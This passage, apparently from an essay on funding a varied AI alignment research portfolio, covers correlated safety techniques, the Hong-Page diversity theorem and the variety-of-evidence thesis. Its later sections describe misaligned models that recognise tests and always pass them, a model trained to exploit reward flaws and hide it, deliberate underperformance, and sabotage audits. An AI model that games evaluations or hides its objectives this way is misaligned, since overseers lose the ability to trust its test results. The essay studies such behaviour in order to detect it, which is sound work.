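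Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate might expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering should be less vulnerable to extreme capability, collusion, emergent misalignment and difficulty in checking. They clearly share only one weakness, generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two. They know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system, so nobody has shown that the combination would work.

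The table is probably most reliable for identifying near-duplicate techniques. It is less reliable for identifying techniques that would fail independently. Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no "yes" in common, but neither would provide safety if developers refused to pay for Scientist AI and models became deceptive early. The conditions may also be correlated, since a sudden jump in capability would probably make answers harder to check and deception more convincing.

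Marking two techniques as vulnerable to the same problem also doesn't show how likely each is to fail. RLHF and debate are both vulnerable to extreme capability, but debate is meant to keep working at levels of capability well beyond the point where unaided human feedback stops being useful. If two techniques fail at different levels of capability, the one that fails later can still provide protection between those levels.

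The choice of techniques also affects the result. Three of the seven are closely related, which makes the set look more correlated. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they note may be valuable in a layered defence because they work so differently. The analysis therefore can't show how correlated the field's safeguards are as a whole. Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory and highly uncertain, and present it mainly as evidence that this kind of analysis is possible.

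### Choosing approaches for what they assume

Krakovna proposed a similar way to choose research in 2017, but started from assumptions rather than failures. In her view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions about advanced AI. Her main example is how similar future systems will be to current ones. Researchers who expect them to be similar tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who doubt this have more reason to work on theory.

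She applied this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose theoretical work many people doubted. She considered the work quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. This corresponds to the last row of the table with the five approaches. If everyone else's work depends on future systems being similar to current ones, an approach that works only if they are different adds its whole chance of success to the total.

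Krakovna also listed assumptions she thought the field was neglecting. One was that a general AI system might consist of many separately trained parts, so some could limit or check others. Another was that such systems might use less popular learning algorithms. Researchers can use a list like this to find gaps in a portfolio, while Dung and Mai's analysis helps them find approaches that overlap.

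The proposal's weak point is the word "reasonable". There are unlimited assumptions that nobody is working on, and an approach that needs an assumption with a 1% chance of being true can't add more than one percentage point to the overall chance of success. Krakovna gave no probabilities, so her proposal can show that an approach is different but not that it is worth funding.

### Whether anyone can judge correlation in advance

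An obvious objection is that nobody can measure these correlations before the approaches succeed or fail, and research on software reliability strongly supports it. To estimate θ(x) directly, an engineer would need a large number of independently written programs, while a real project has two or three. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls Eckhardt and Lee's model essentially conceptual for this reason. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the level of reliability life-critical software needs, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

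Engineers have somewhat better data on hardware. Littlewood cites estimates that when one component fails, the chance that a common cause has also disabled the others is between 7% and 40%. A manufacturer can observe many copies of the same pump, but alignment researchers have few approaches to study, and the highly capable systems that matter most don't exist yet.

Choosing what to fund requires much less information than certifying an aircraft. If five approaches all depend on one assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed the chance that the assumption is true. A funder can use this limit without estimating the correlation between the approaches.

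Even a rough probability for the shared assumption can be enough to decide what to fund. Suppose each of the five approaches still has a 20% chance overall, but the funder is unsure how likely the assumption is to be true. If its probability is below about 74%, the independent approach with a 10% chance is a better addition than a sixth approach from the same family. A funder who thinks the probability is somewhere between 30% and 60% can therefore choose the independent approach without narrowing the range. If she is almost certain that the assumption is true, the sixth approach is better because it is twice as likely to work.

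Researchers could also measure some correlations directly by applying several safety techniques to the same set of models with planted faults, then comparing the number of faults that all the techniques miss with the number expected if the techniques failed independently. This test would resemble the experiment with 27 programs, and it could reveal that two apparently different techniques miss the same kinds of faults. But it would only cover techniques that already work well enough to test, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

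Lists of assumptions are least useful for finding the ones nobody thought to write down. Knight and Leveson found that about half the faults in their experiment involved two or more programs, and they thought none of these shared faults came from flaws in the specification. Nobody could have predicted from a careful list of the specification's assumptions that four people would compare cosines. The examples of AI systems in Krakovna's post likewise came mostly from reinforcement learning, and the post did not mention language models, which soon became central to the field.

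Approaches that share no listed assumption may therefore still fail together. The 67% chance for five independent approaches is better treated as optimistic unless there is a specific reason to think some would succeed where others fail. A funder could improve the list by asking critics of each approach to write part of it, since an approach's own researchers are the least likely to notice what they all take for granted.

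## Varied researchers compared with copies of the best one

An outsider can help a team even if she is less skilled than its members. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, gave formal conditions under which a random group of problem solvers does better than a group of the individually best ones, and summarised the result as "diversity trumps ability". Critics have attacked both the mathematics and how people use it. The argument is still useful for finding out when varied researchers are worth more than copies of the best one, because a real team may or may not meet each of its conditions.

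### The theorem

Let X be a finite set of possible solutions to a problem, such as designs for an engine. A function V gives each solution a value between 0 and 1, and only one solution, x*, has the value 1. A problem solver is a rule φ (phi) that starts at some solution x and searches for better ones until it can't find any more. It stops at φ(x), which is never worse than x, and running it again from φ(x) changes nothing.

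A solver's ability is the average value it reaches,

Σ ν(x) V(φ(x)),

where ν(x) is the chance that the search starts at x. The theorem also needs these conditions:

- **Difficulty:** no solver reaches x* from every starting point.
- **Diversity:** for every solution except x*, at least one solver in the pool moves somewhere else when it starts there.
- **Uniqueness:** one solver has a higher ability than all the others.
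- **Teamwork:** a group gets stuck only where every member is stuck. This happens if, for instance, members take turns and each starts where the last one stopped.

Suppose one group consists of N₁ solvers drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. A second group consists of the N₁ solvers with the highest ability from a separate, larger draw of N solvers made in the same way. Under Hong and Page's theorem, with probability 1, there are values of N₁ and N for which the random group does better than the group of the best.

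The proof has two halves. The first shows that a large enough random group will almost certainly reach x* from any starting point. Let m be the probability of drawing the least likely solver. At any solution other than x*, some solver can move, so a randomly drawn one is stuck there with probability at most 1 − m. The probability that all N₁ solvers in the group are stuck there is at most (1 − m)^N₁, which falls towards zero as the group grows.

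The other half concerns the best solvers. As N grows, the draw includes more copies of the one best solver. Once it includes N₁ copies, they fill the whole group. The copies all get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one alone, and one alone sometimes fails because of the difficulty condition.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers, each assigned a number on a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six numbers, since the chance of missing any is below 0.1%. In 10,000 rolls, the best solver's number will almost certainly come up at least fifty times, so the top fifty solvers will all be copies of the best one. Hong and Page acknowledge that the top performers are identical because the proof assumes a finite set of solutions. In their more general version, the top performers are only similar.

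### A ring of six solutions

A small example shows how the conditions work. Six solutions are arranged in a ring, so the first follows the last, and their values in order are 1, 2, 3, 0, 6 and 4. Rule S1 keeps moving forward one place at a time as long as each step improves the value. Rule S2 does the same with steps of two places. In the last column of the table, the rules take turns, starting with S1.

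| Starting value | S1 stops at | S2 stops at | S1 and S2 stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4.17** | **4.67** | **5.67** |

S2 is the better solver, but adding a second copy of it leaves the average at 4.67. Adding S1 instead raises the average to 5.67 if S1 moves first, because S1 can move from places where S2 is stuck. Starting from 2, for example, S1 moves to 3, and S2 then moves to 6. If S2 moves first, the average is only 5.33, because S2 jumps from 0 to 4, where both solvers are stuck.

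Neither rule can leave the last place, because the values one and two places ahead are 1 and 2. The diversity condition fails there, and no number of copies of S1 and S2 can get from 4 to 6.

Suppose the pool also contains S5, which steps five places forward, or in effect one place back. It can move from 4 to 6, so the condition now holds, and the three rules together reach 6 from every starting point, even though S5 averages only 4.33 alone. Without S2, S1 and S5 average 4.5, which is worse than S2 alone. Two different solvers can therefore do worse than the best one if neither can make the moves that the best one makes.

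Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a similar example and points out that the large random group in the proof almost certainly includes the best solver. The theorem therefore compares the best solver plus others with the best solver plus copies of that solver. For a laboratory, this is an argument for adding different people to a team that already has its best researcher, but not for leaving that researcher out.

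### The simulation

Hong and Page's computer simulation supports a bolder claim, since its random groups usually leave out the best solver. The simulation uses a ring of 2,000 solutions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three different step sizes from 1 to 12 in a fixed order, so there are 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the steps 1, 4 and 11 checks the solution one place ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then does the same for 4 places ahead and 11 places ahead, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value.

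In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually, and ten chosen at random averaged 85.6. Working as groups, however, the ten random solvers scored 94.7 and the ten best scored 93.2. The averages over 50 runs were similar.

| Group size | Largest step | Group of the best | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
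| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random group's lead shrank when the groups grew from 10 to 20 solvers, because adding the next-best ten solvers made the group of top solvers more varied.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 rings, and the random group beat the group of top solvers 97.6% of the time. Their data also show how alike the top solvers are. On one ring, all nine top solvers used the steps 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve possible step sizes. Nine random solvers would use about eleven on average.

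The result is reliable for this model, but the model's solvers are almost equally good. The worst scored 97% as high as the best, so choosing at random gave up very little ability. Ten human researchers chosen at random from everyone who applied would probably differ far more.

### Objections to the theorem, and replies

Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) found that the theorem was false as published. The diversity condition requires that, for every solution except the best one, x*, some solver can move to a different solution, but the move isn't necessarily an improvement. If two solutions have the same value, one solver might move from the first to the second and another might move back, so the group never reaches x*. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value. Grim and colleagues consider this a minor correction, and Page had already added a suitable assumption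 in a 2007 book.

Romaniega also found a counterexample to Hong and Page's claim that there must be a single best solver if all solutions have different values and every starting point is equally likely. In it, two solvers tie for first place, get stuck in different places and together always find x*, so no random group can beat them. This matters because it shows that the theorem depends on the top performers being alike. If a laboratory's best candidates already differ from each other, it should hire them.

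Thompson mainly objects that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its conditions already imply that one solver sometimes fails, that copies of it add nothing and that everyone together always succeeds. The conclusion follows almost at once, and the probability theory only makes it look deeper. Romaniega agrees and gives a short proof without probability. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replies that Thompson's criticisms are mistaken, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. Both sides have a point, since a simple theorem can usefully show which assumptions lead to a conclusion but can't provide evidence that those assumptions are true.

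The theorem's least realistic assumption is that extra copies add nothing. Thompson observes that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people would divide the work. Romaniega makes the same point by arguing that a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao could surely make more progress on a hard problem than one. In Jones's model of research, the assumption corresponds to setting λ to zero, so that doubling the number of copies doesn't raise output at all. Even copies of an AI model can split up a task or begin from different random choices.

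The simulation avoids some of these criticisms because it doesn't fill the group of best solvers with identical ones. But Thompson shows that it also breaks the theorem's conditions. When the largest step is 20, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest point lies within the next 20 places, a chance of about 1% on a ring of 2,000. The theorem therefore can't explain the simulation's results, and each has to be judged separately.

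Thompson also argued that the random group won because of its randomness rather than its diversity. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing two solvers' lists position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible score on that measure, they did worse than a typical random group. But that measure is poor, because it treats the steps 5, 6, 9 and the steps 9, 5, 6 as completely different. In reply, Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) showed that diverse groups clearly beat random ones on some other measures. Grim and colleagues found the same for groups chosen to include as many different step sizes as possible. This reply is convincing, because a random group does well by being able to try many kinds of step, and a group chosen for that variety does even better.

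### When the best performers win

On a random ring, a solver's score on one problem barely predicts its score on the next. Grim and colleagues argue that the top performers there are lucky rather than expert, since an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind. They tested rings where neighbouring solutions have similar values, as they would in a field where small improvements lead towards a good answer.

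To make such a ring, they gave random values only to points that were an average of x places apart, where x is the "smoothing factor", and drew straight lines between them. With steps of up to 12, the random group did better when the smoothing factor was below 4, and the group of the best did slightly better when it was above 4. At a smoothing factor of 6, the group of the best averaged 0.760 and the random group 0.756.

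Expertise also appeared on these smoother rings. At a smoothing factor of 4, nearly all the top solvers used a step of 1, which climbs a slope without overshooting, and a step of 12, which can cross a valley. The same steps also worked on new rings, so past performance became a reason to choose a solver.

Other changes to the model favoured variety again. With a smoothing factor of 8, random groups won again once the largest possible step reached 24. They also did better in a "tournament", where all members search from the same point and the best result becomes everyone's next starting point, although Hong and Page had reported that the method of working together made no difference. Larger groups favoured random members and smaller groups favoured the best, and in many respects groups that mixed the two did better than either.

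In the simulations in *Better than best* (Wu, 2024), groups whose members each copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. Always copying the best solution can remove differences that the group would have needed later.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) also replicated Hong and Page's models, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, and are more sceptical. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that these models can't provide reliable evidence of when it does. The sensitivity that Grim and colleagues found supports this view. Nobody knows the smoothing factor of alignment research, so a funder can't use the models to determine which kind of group should do better.

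A funder can consider the type of work when deciding how much weight to give past results. In work such as improving a training method, researchers can make small changes and measure each one. Someone who did this well last year will probably do it well again, so past results are a good reason to hire them. In a new theoretical area, a celebrated result may reveal little about who will have the next one, so a funder loses less by choosing people for their differences. The funder could check how well researchers' success on one problem has predicted their success on the next.

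### Whether alignment researchers can recognise a better idea

In Hong and Page's model, everyone sees the true value of every solution they consider, so the group keeps each improvement and never mistakes a worse answer for a better one. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* objects to models of science that make this assumption, because scientists with the same evidence may disagree about an approach's value.

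The assumption is reasonable for some alignment problems. Researchers can count how many planted faults a tool finds, and they can check a mathematical proof, though not always whether the theorem describes a real AI system. But an argument that a new model is safe could pass careful review and still be wrong, as in the earlier warning about automated research.

A varied team is then at a disadvantage because it produces more kinds of wrong answer and its members may judge them by different standards. Suppose copies of the best researcher have a 40% chance of producing a sound idea, and reviewers would pick it out 90% of the time. The laboratory ends up with a sound idea 36% of the time. A varied team with a 60% chance of producing a sound idea does better only if reviewers would pick that idea out more than 60% of the time.

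Many decisions about AI safety, such as whether to release a model, are yes-or-no questions rather than searches for the best of many solutions. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf notes that nobody had systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise for small groups discussing such questions. A laboratory therefore shouldn't assume that a team chosen to search widely for new methods would also be the best one to decide on a release.

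### Whether newcomers are good enough

The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse. This excludes someone who sends a team in the wrong direction for six months, or whose mistakes take up more of the best researcher's time than her ideas save. In Hong and Page's hiring example, the 1,000 applicants score between 60% and 90% on a relevant test, so even the weakest is capable.

In the model, passing work from one person to another also takes no time or effort. But a physicist who joins an interpretability team may need months to understand why her colleagues are stuck before she can help. Hong and Page acknowledge this problem and suggest that firms might hire people who describe a problem in similar ways but search for solutions differently, because such people can understand each other's results.

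This rule is useful for a small team, but if everyone describes alignment as a problem of finding features in a network, the team may never consider a solution that this description leaves out. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, has argued for including different "shapes of mind" in the field, which would mean variety in how people describe the problem as well as in how they search. A field can accommodate more of this variety than a single team can, because its groups don't need to talk to each other every day.

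Hong and Page also distinguish differences in thinking from differences in race, gender or age. The two may be related, but their theorem concerns only differences in thinking. Ten people of different nationalities who took the same machine learning course may all get stuck at the same point in a problem.

### How large a skill gap variety can make up for

Researchers' output is far more unequal than the scores in the simulation. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of people with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two and one with ten. Paper counts depend on money, luck and career length as well as skill, but differences this large make it hard to believe that the best researcher is only 3% better than the worst.

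Top researchers also affect other people's work. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2010) studied 112 eminent academic scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. This lasting loss suggests that other colleagues could not easily supply the same ideas.

The best-of-many calculation used earlier for diminishing returns shows roughly how much variety can make up for lower skill. Here it assumes that attempts by different people are independent, while attempts by copies of the best researcher have a correlation of 0.75. The last column shows how many standard deviations better her average attempt must be than theirs for the copies to do as well as the varied group.

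| Number of attempts | Gain from taking the best: copies | Gain from taking the best: varied group | Skill gap at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

With ten attempts, the laboratory should choose the copies if the best researcher's average attempt is more than 0.77 standard deviations better than the others'. With 1,000 attempts, it should choose the varied group even if that gap is twice as large. This agrees with Grim and colleagues' finding that larger groups benefit more from variety.

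The result depends heavily on how much the copies repeat themselves. If the correlation between their attempts is 0.25 rather than 0.75, a skill gap of only about 0.2 is enough for them to match ten different people. Different people's attempts won't be fully independent either, especially if they trained together, and this would also favour the copies. If a problem requires knowledge that only the best researcher has, the others may be unable to solve it however many try.

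### Evidence from scientific teams

Studies of real teams find modest benefits from variety. In 2018 Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues analysed more than 9 million papers and compared five kinds of diversity among authors: ethnicity, discipline, gender, institution and years of experience. Ethnic diversity had the strongest correlation with citations. Papers by ethnically diverse teams had about 11% more impact than the otherwise similar papers they were matched with.

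This isn't good evidence of better problem solving. Authors with different backgrounds may know different people, who then cite the paper. Successful scientists may also find it easier to attract collaborators from around the world, and matching can't account for everything that makes them successful. The study also doesn't show what would have happened if a team had replaced its strongest member with someone less similar to the others.

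Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) studied differences in ideas, rather than in authors, across 17.9 million papers. They looked at which journals each paper cited together and treated rare pairings as a sign of an unusual combination of ideas. Papers that were mostly very conventional but included a few unusual combinations were about twice as likely as others to be among the most cited. Teams were 38% more likely than single authors to add an unusual combination to familiar material. If the same holds in alignment, a team of specialists with one or two outsiders may do better than a team of only outsiders, much as mixed groups did well in the simulations.

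The closest real case to Hong and Page's model is a set of scientific contests. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) studied 166 problems that companies' laboratories had opened to outsiders. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and those whose expertise was further from the problem's field were more likely to submit a winning solution. The reviewers didn't know who had submitted each solution, so they couldn't hold an outsider's reputation against her.

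In these contests, the companies could judge whether a solution worked, and the scientists chose problems they thought they could solve. Alignment research often lacks these conditions. A company also paid only for solutions it wanted, so it lost little more than reviewing time on bad entries. A laboratory that hires ten unusual researchers has to pay all ten, so it needs to be more confident that one of them will succeed than a company does before opening a contest.

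## What different sources of evidence add

Outsiders may also help a field by noticing facts that its members overlook. A new source of evidence can lead to an idea nobody had considered (discovery) or help researchers check a suspicion they already have (confirmation). Variety can help with both, but for different reasons.

### Why researchers might notice different things

In 2022 Adam Shimi argued that evidence about alignment is scattered, so no single method will find most of it. He pictured a problem as a space containing pieces of evidence. The space has too many dimensions for anyone to see all of it, so each researcher works with a simplified view that makes some pieces easy to find and hides others. In this picture, a "shape of mind" is the kind of simplification someone tends to use.

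Shimi thought that people's ways of thinking come from their education, deep knowledge of a subject and life outside research. For example, John Wentworth approaches alignment like a statistical physicist, while Paul Christiano approaches it like a theoretical computer scientist. Someone with an unusual background may notice an assumption that everyone else finds too obvious to mention. Shimi ran a programme called Refine to find such people.

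Shimi makes a stronger claim than Hong and Page, whose problem solvers all see the same solutions. In his account, researchers differ in which facts they can see at all, so even a hundred copies of the best researcher might all overlook the same fact. However, he didn't measure how scattered the evidence is. If most of it lies in one place, such as the internal activity of large models, most researchers should work there.

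### Four levels of variety

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) notes that endorsing plurality in general is not very informative, and that the interesting question is how to specify it. Shimi specified plurality by separating four levels at which research can vary.

| Level | What varies | When Shimi thinks variety is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The methods and ideas that one researcher or tradition uses | Evidence is thinly scattered, so no single method finds much |
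| Approach | Lines of research on the same version of the problem | There is more than one good place to look |
| Operationalization | The choices that turn a vague problem into a concrete one | Several versions are fairly productive, even if one is much better |
| Problem | The problem itself | Evidence about another problem also bears on the original |

Individual archaeologists often need varied evidence. To reconstruct a fifth-century human sacrifice at the Maya city of Tikal, one team combined the condition of the burned bones, isotopes that indicated where the victims came from, colonial texts, oral stories, architecture and images. Physicists have sometimes managed with much less variety. Shimi gives the examples of Einstein and Boltzmann, whose general principles led them to a rich supply of evidence.

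Operationalization, or how a researcher pictures the problem, is easier to overlook. One alignment researcher may take the problem to be making systems like today's do what people want, while another imagines a future system that works more like a human brain. Teams with different methods can still share one of these pictures. Shimi warned that researchers absorb an operationalization so thoroughly that they stop questioning it. He expected variety to be most useful in operationalizations and approaches.

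Shimi was much less keen on varying the problem. If researchers can choose among several problems, they tend to work on the easier ones and avoid the hard part of the original. This is fine when the aim is to learn about the world in general, but alignment researchers need to solve a particular problem. He couldn't find a historical case in which this kind of variety had helped.

It is easier to study why chatbots flatter their users than to find out whether a system more capable than its overseers is deceiving them. Work on flattery helps with deception only if the two have something in common, such as a similar cause in training. A funder could ask applicants which result about flattery would change how researchers look for deception. If they can't name one, the project may still be useful, but the funder shouldn't count it as another attempt at detecting deception.

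### How chemists found the formula of water

Shimi took several examples from *Is Water H₂O?*, a 2012 book by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang. One is a problem chemists faced in the early nineteenth century. They knew that water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, but they couldn't work out from this how many atoms of each were in a molecule. If a molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, an oxygen atom weighs sixteen times as much. Chemists needed either the formula or the atomic weights to work out the other, and they had neither.

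Chemists developed several systems, each tying the idea of an atom to a different kind of observation. Some chemists used only weights. Others also measured the volumes of gases. Two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, so if equal volumes contain equal numbers of particles, water has twice as many hydrogen atoms as oxygen atoms. But nobody could directly check this extra assumption about equal volumes. Other systems relied on what an electric current could separate, which parts of a compound chemists could replace, or how atoms might be arranged in space.

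No system worked well for everything. The weight system worked well for analyzing what substances contained, and the electrical system for substances that a current splits cleanly. The chemists who studied replacement eventually arrived at valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, and concluded that an oxygen atom holds two hydrogen atoms and a carbon atom holds four. Their formulas matched those from weights and gas volumes well enough for the systems to merge, and treating carbon as a tetrahedron linked them to the work on spatial arrangement. By the 1860s, chemists agreed on essentially the modern formulas. Chang argues that each system contributed facts that would have been hard to reach with the others.

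This is a good example of how variety can help, but weak evidence of how often it does, because Shimi was looking for cases in which variety had succeeded. He also gave examples of fields that did well with a single framework, including Newtonian mechanics and comparative linguistics. Comparative linguists used one method to reconstruct many features of the lost ancestor of the Indo-European languages.

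No one can rerun the history of chemistry with fewer systems. Amedeo Avogadro published the assumption about gas volumes in 1811, about half a century before chemists agreed. Chemists may have needed evidence from the other systems before they had reason to believe him, or they might have reached the answer sooner by concentrating on his. A fairer test would start with a list of problems that were open on some past date, record how many operationalizations researchers were using for each, and see which problems they solved first. It would also need to count the confusion and extra work of maintaining several systems, which Shimi deliberately left out.

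### Three different tests compared with one test repeated

The match between the formulas was convincing because the two methods could go wrong in different ways. A mistake about gas volumes would not have caused a matching mistake about valency.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of this effect. The odds on a claim after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio,

P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false).

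Suppose the odds on a claim are even and three tests each favour it 3 to 1. If their errors are independent, the odds become 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If they share an error that makes them always right or wrong together, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 75%.

Most real tests are between these extremes. Suppose aligned models always pass a behavioural test and misaligned models pass a third of the time, so a single pass triples the odds that a model is aligned. Suppose also that a fifth of misaligned models recognise tests and always pass them, while the rest have a one in six chance of passing each test, independently of the others. The table starts from even odds and assumes that the inspection works equally well on models that recognise tests.

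| Favourable evidence | Probability that the model is aligned |
|---|---|
| One behavioural test | 75.0% |
| Three behavioural tests | 83.1% |
| Four behavioural tests | 83.3% |
| Three behavioural tests and an inspection of internals that favours alignment 1.5 to 1 | 88.0% |
| Three behavioural tests and an inspection of internals that favours alignment 3 to 1 | 93.6% |

Even a thousand behavioural tests couldn't raise the probability above 83.3%, because the models that recognise tests would pass them all. A fairly poor inspection of the model's internals is therefore more useful than a fourth good behavioural test. But if only one misaligned model in 1,000 recognised tests, the fourth test would multiply the odds by about 2.9 and be a better choice than the inspection. The value of a new source depends on how much of the remaining doubt comes from an error that the existing sources share.

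### When one source is better than two

The variety-of-evidence thesis is the philosophical claim that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis has exceptions when nobody knows whether the sources are reliable.

In their model, a reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. Let r be the chance that an instrument is reliable. If a claim is directly testable, two positive reports from the same instrument have a likelihood ratio of

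[r + (1 − r)a²] / [(1 − r)a²],

and one positive report from each of two independent instruments gives

[r + (1 − r)a]² / [(1 − r)a]².

Suppose r and a are both 0.2 and the claim starts at a probability of 50%. Two positive reports from one instrument raise that probability to 88%, but one from each of two instruments raises it only to 84%. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument is reliable. The chance that it is reliable rises from 20% to 38% after the first report and 76% after the second. With two instruments, each one's chance of being reliable rises only to 46%.

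In this model, one instrument is better than two whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 0.5. If a and r are both 0.5, two instruments are better, at 90% compared with 83% for one.

The exception depends heavily on what "unreliable" means. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (François Claveau, 2013) treats an unreliable source as consistently biased, like a thermometer stuck at one temperature. Repeating the measurement doesn't show whether it is stuck. With r and a at 0.2 again, two reports from one source now give 69%, while two sources still give 84%. Under this assumption, two fully independent sources always do better than one.

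Claveau's assumption seems to fit many problems in AI evaluation better. An automated grader that favours confident answers will probably favour them again next time, and a model that recognises a test will often recognise it the second time. Language models choose their words partly at random, so rerunning a test can reveal whether a strange answer was a fluke, but it probably won't reveal a lasting bias.

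Claveau also found a smaller exception, in which making partly independent sources slightly more independent weakens the support they give. This can happen only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent in two ways, and that the exception disappears with a simpler measure. This reply doesn't remove the exceptions that Bovens and Hartmann found, which arise when comparing one source with two fully independent ones.

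Evidence can also vary in which consequence of a hypothesis it tests. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* gives an example, adapted here to an audit, in which this kind of variety is harmful even though the source is probably reliable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If it does, it has a 33% chance of committing sabotage in any given scenario. Otherwise, it has a 1% chance. An automated grader reads the transcripts. There is a 75% chance that the grader is reliable, about an 8% chance that it always reports sabotage, and about a 17% chance that it never does.

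If the grader reports sabotage in one scenario, the probability of a hidden goal rises to 79%. If it then reports sabotage in a different scenario, the probability falls to 67%. Even a model with a hidden goal would commit sabotage in both scenarios only about 11% of the time, so a biased grader becomes the more likely explanation for both reports. The auditor would do better to ask another grader, or a person, to read the first transcript.

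Claveau and Grenier found that slightly more variety in the consequences did not strengthen the evidence in about 28% of the combinations of values they examined. Some of these combinations are much more realistic than others, so exceptions may be more or less common in practice. They conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb but not a general law.

In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider partially biased sources, such as medical studies that a drug company pays for. In their model, repeating the same kind of study can be better than using a different one, but only if a biased study would separate true claims from false ones better than an unbiased study does. This condition can be hard to meet. Suppose an unbiased study confirms 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a ratio of 16 to 1. A biased study that confirms every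 true claim would be less informative if it also confirmed more than 6.25% of false ones.

Another account, from the philosopher Paul Horwich, is that varied evidence helps by eliminating rival hypotheses. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* notes that his account supports the value of variety only within a fairly narrow domain, but the idea is still a practical way to choose a test. A model might pass a safety test because it is aligned, because it recognised the test or because it lacked the skill to do harm. Repeating a similar test would not distinguish between these explanations. A disguised test could rule out the second, and measuring the model's skill directly could rule out the third.

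### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers face the same choice when they justify the use of safety-critical software. One argument that a program is safe may come from testing, and another from a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood studied arguments with two such "legs" and asked whether diversity makes arguments more trustworthy, as it can make systems more reliable.

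One leg may be flawed because the tests don't resemble real use, and the other because the specification leaves out something important. As with two programs, both legs are more likely to fail together if their flaws are related. If each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, both are unsound 1% of the time. If half of each leg's 10% comes from a shared flaw, both are unsound 5.3% of the time. The second leg then removes only about half of the doubt, rather than nine tenths.

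A safety argument about an AI model could combine evidence that the model behaved well in thousands of tests with evidence that probes of its internal activity found no sign of deception. The first depends on the model acting the same way when nobody is testing it, and the second on the probes being able to detect the relevant kind of deception. These assumptions are different enough to make the combination valuable. But if the same team wrote the list of harmful behaviours used for both, anything missing from the list weakens both.

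Each leg also has to support the whole claim. If the tests cover only conversation and the probes cover only computer code, the developer needs both legs to be sound. If each leg independently has a 10% chance of being unsound, there is a 19% chance that at least one is, so the argument is weaker than a single leg that covered everything with the same 10% chance of being unsound.

### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

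Researchers can compare sources of evidence by asking people to find a fault planted in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it. In another experiment, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that access to the models' behaviour alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately performed below their ability. Four teams are too few to compare methods well, and a team can't investigate the same model again once it knows the answer.

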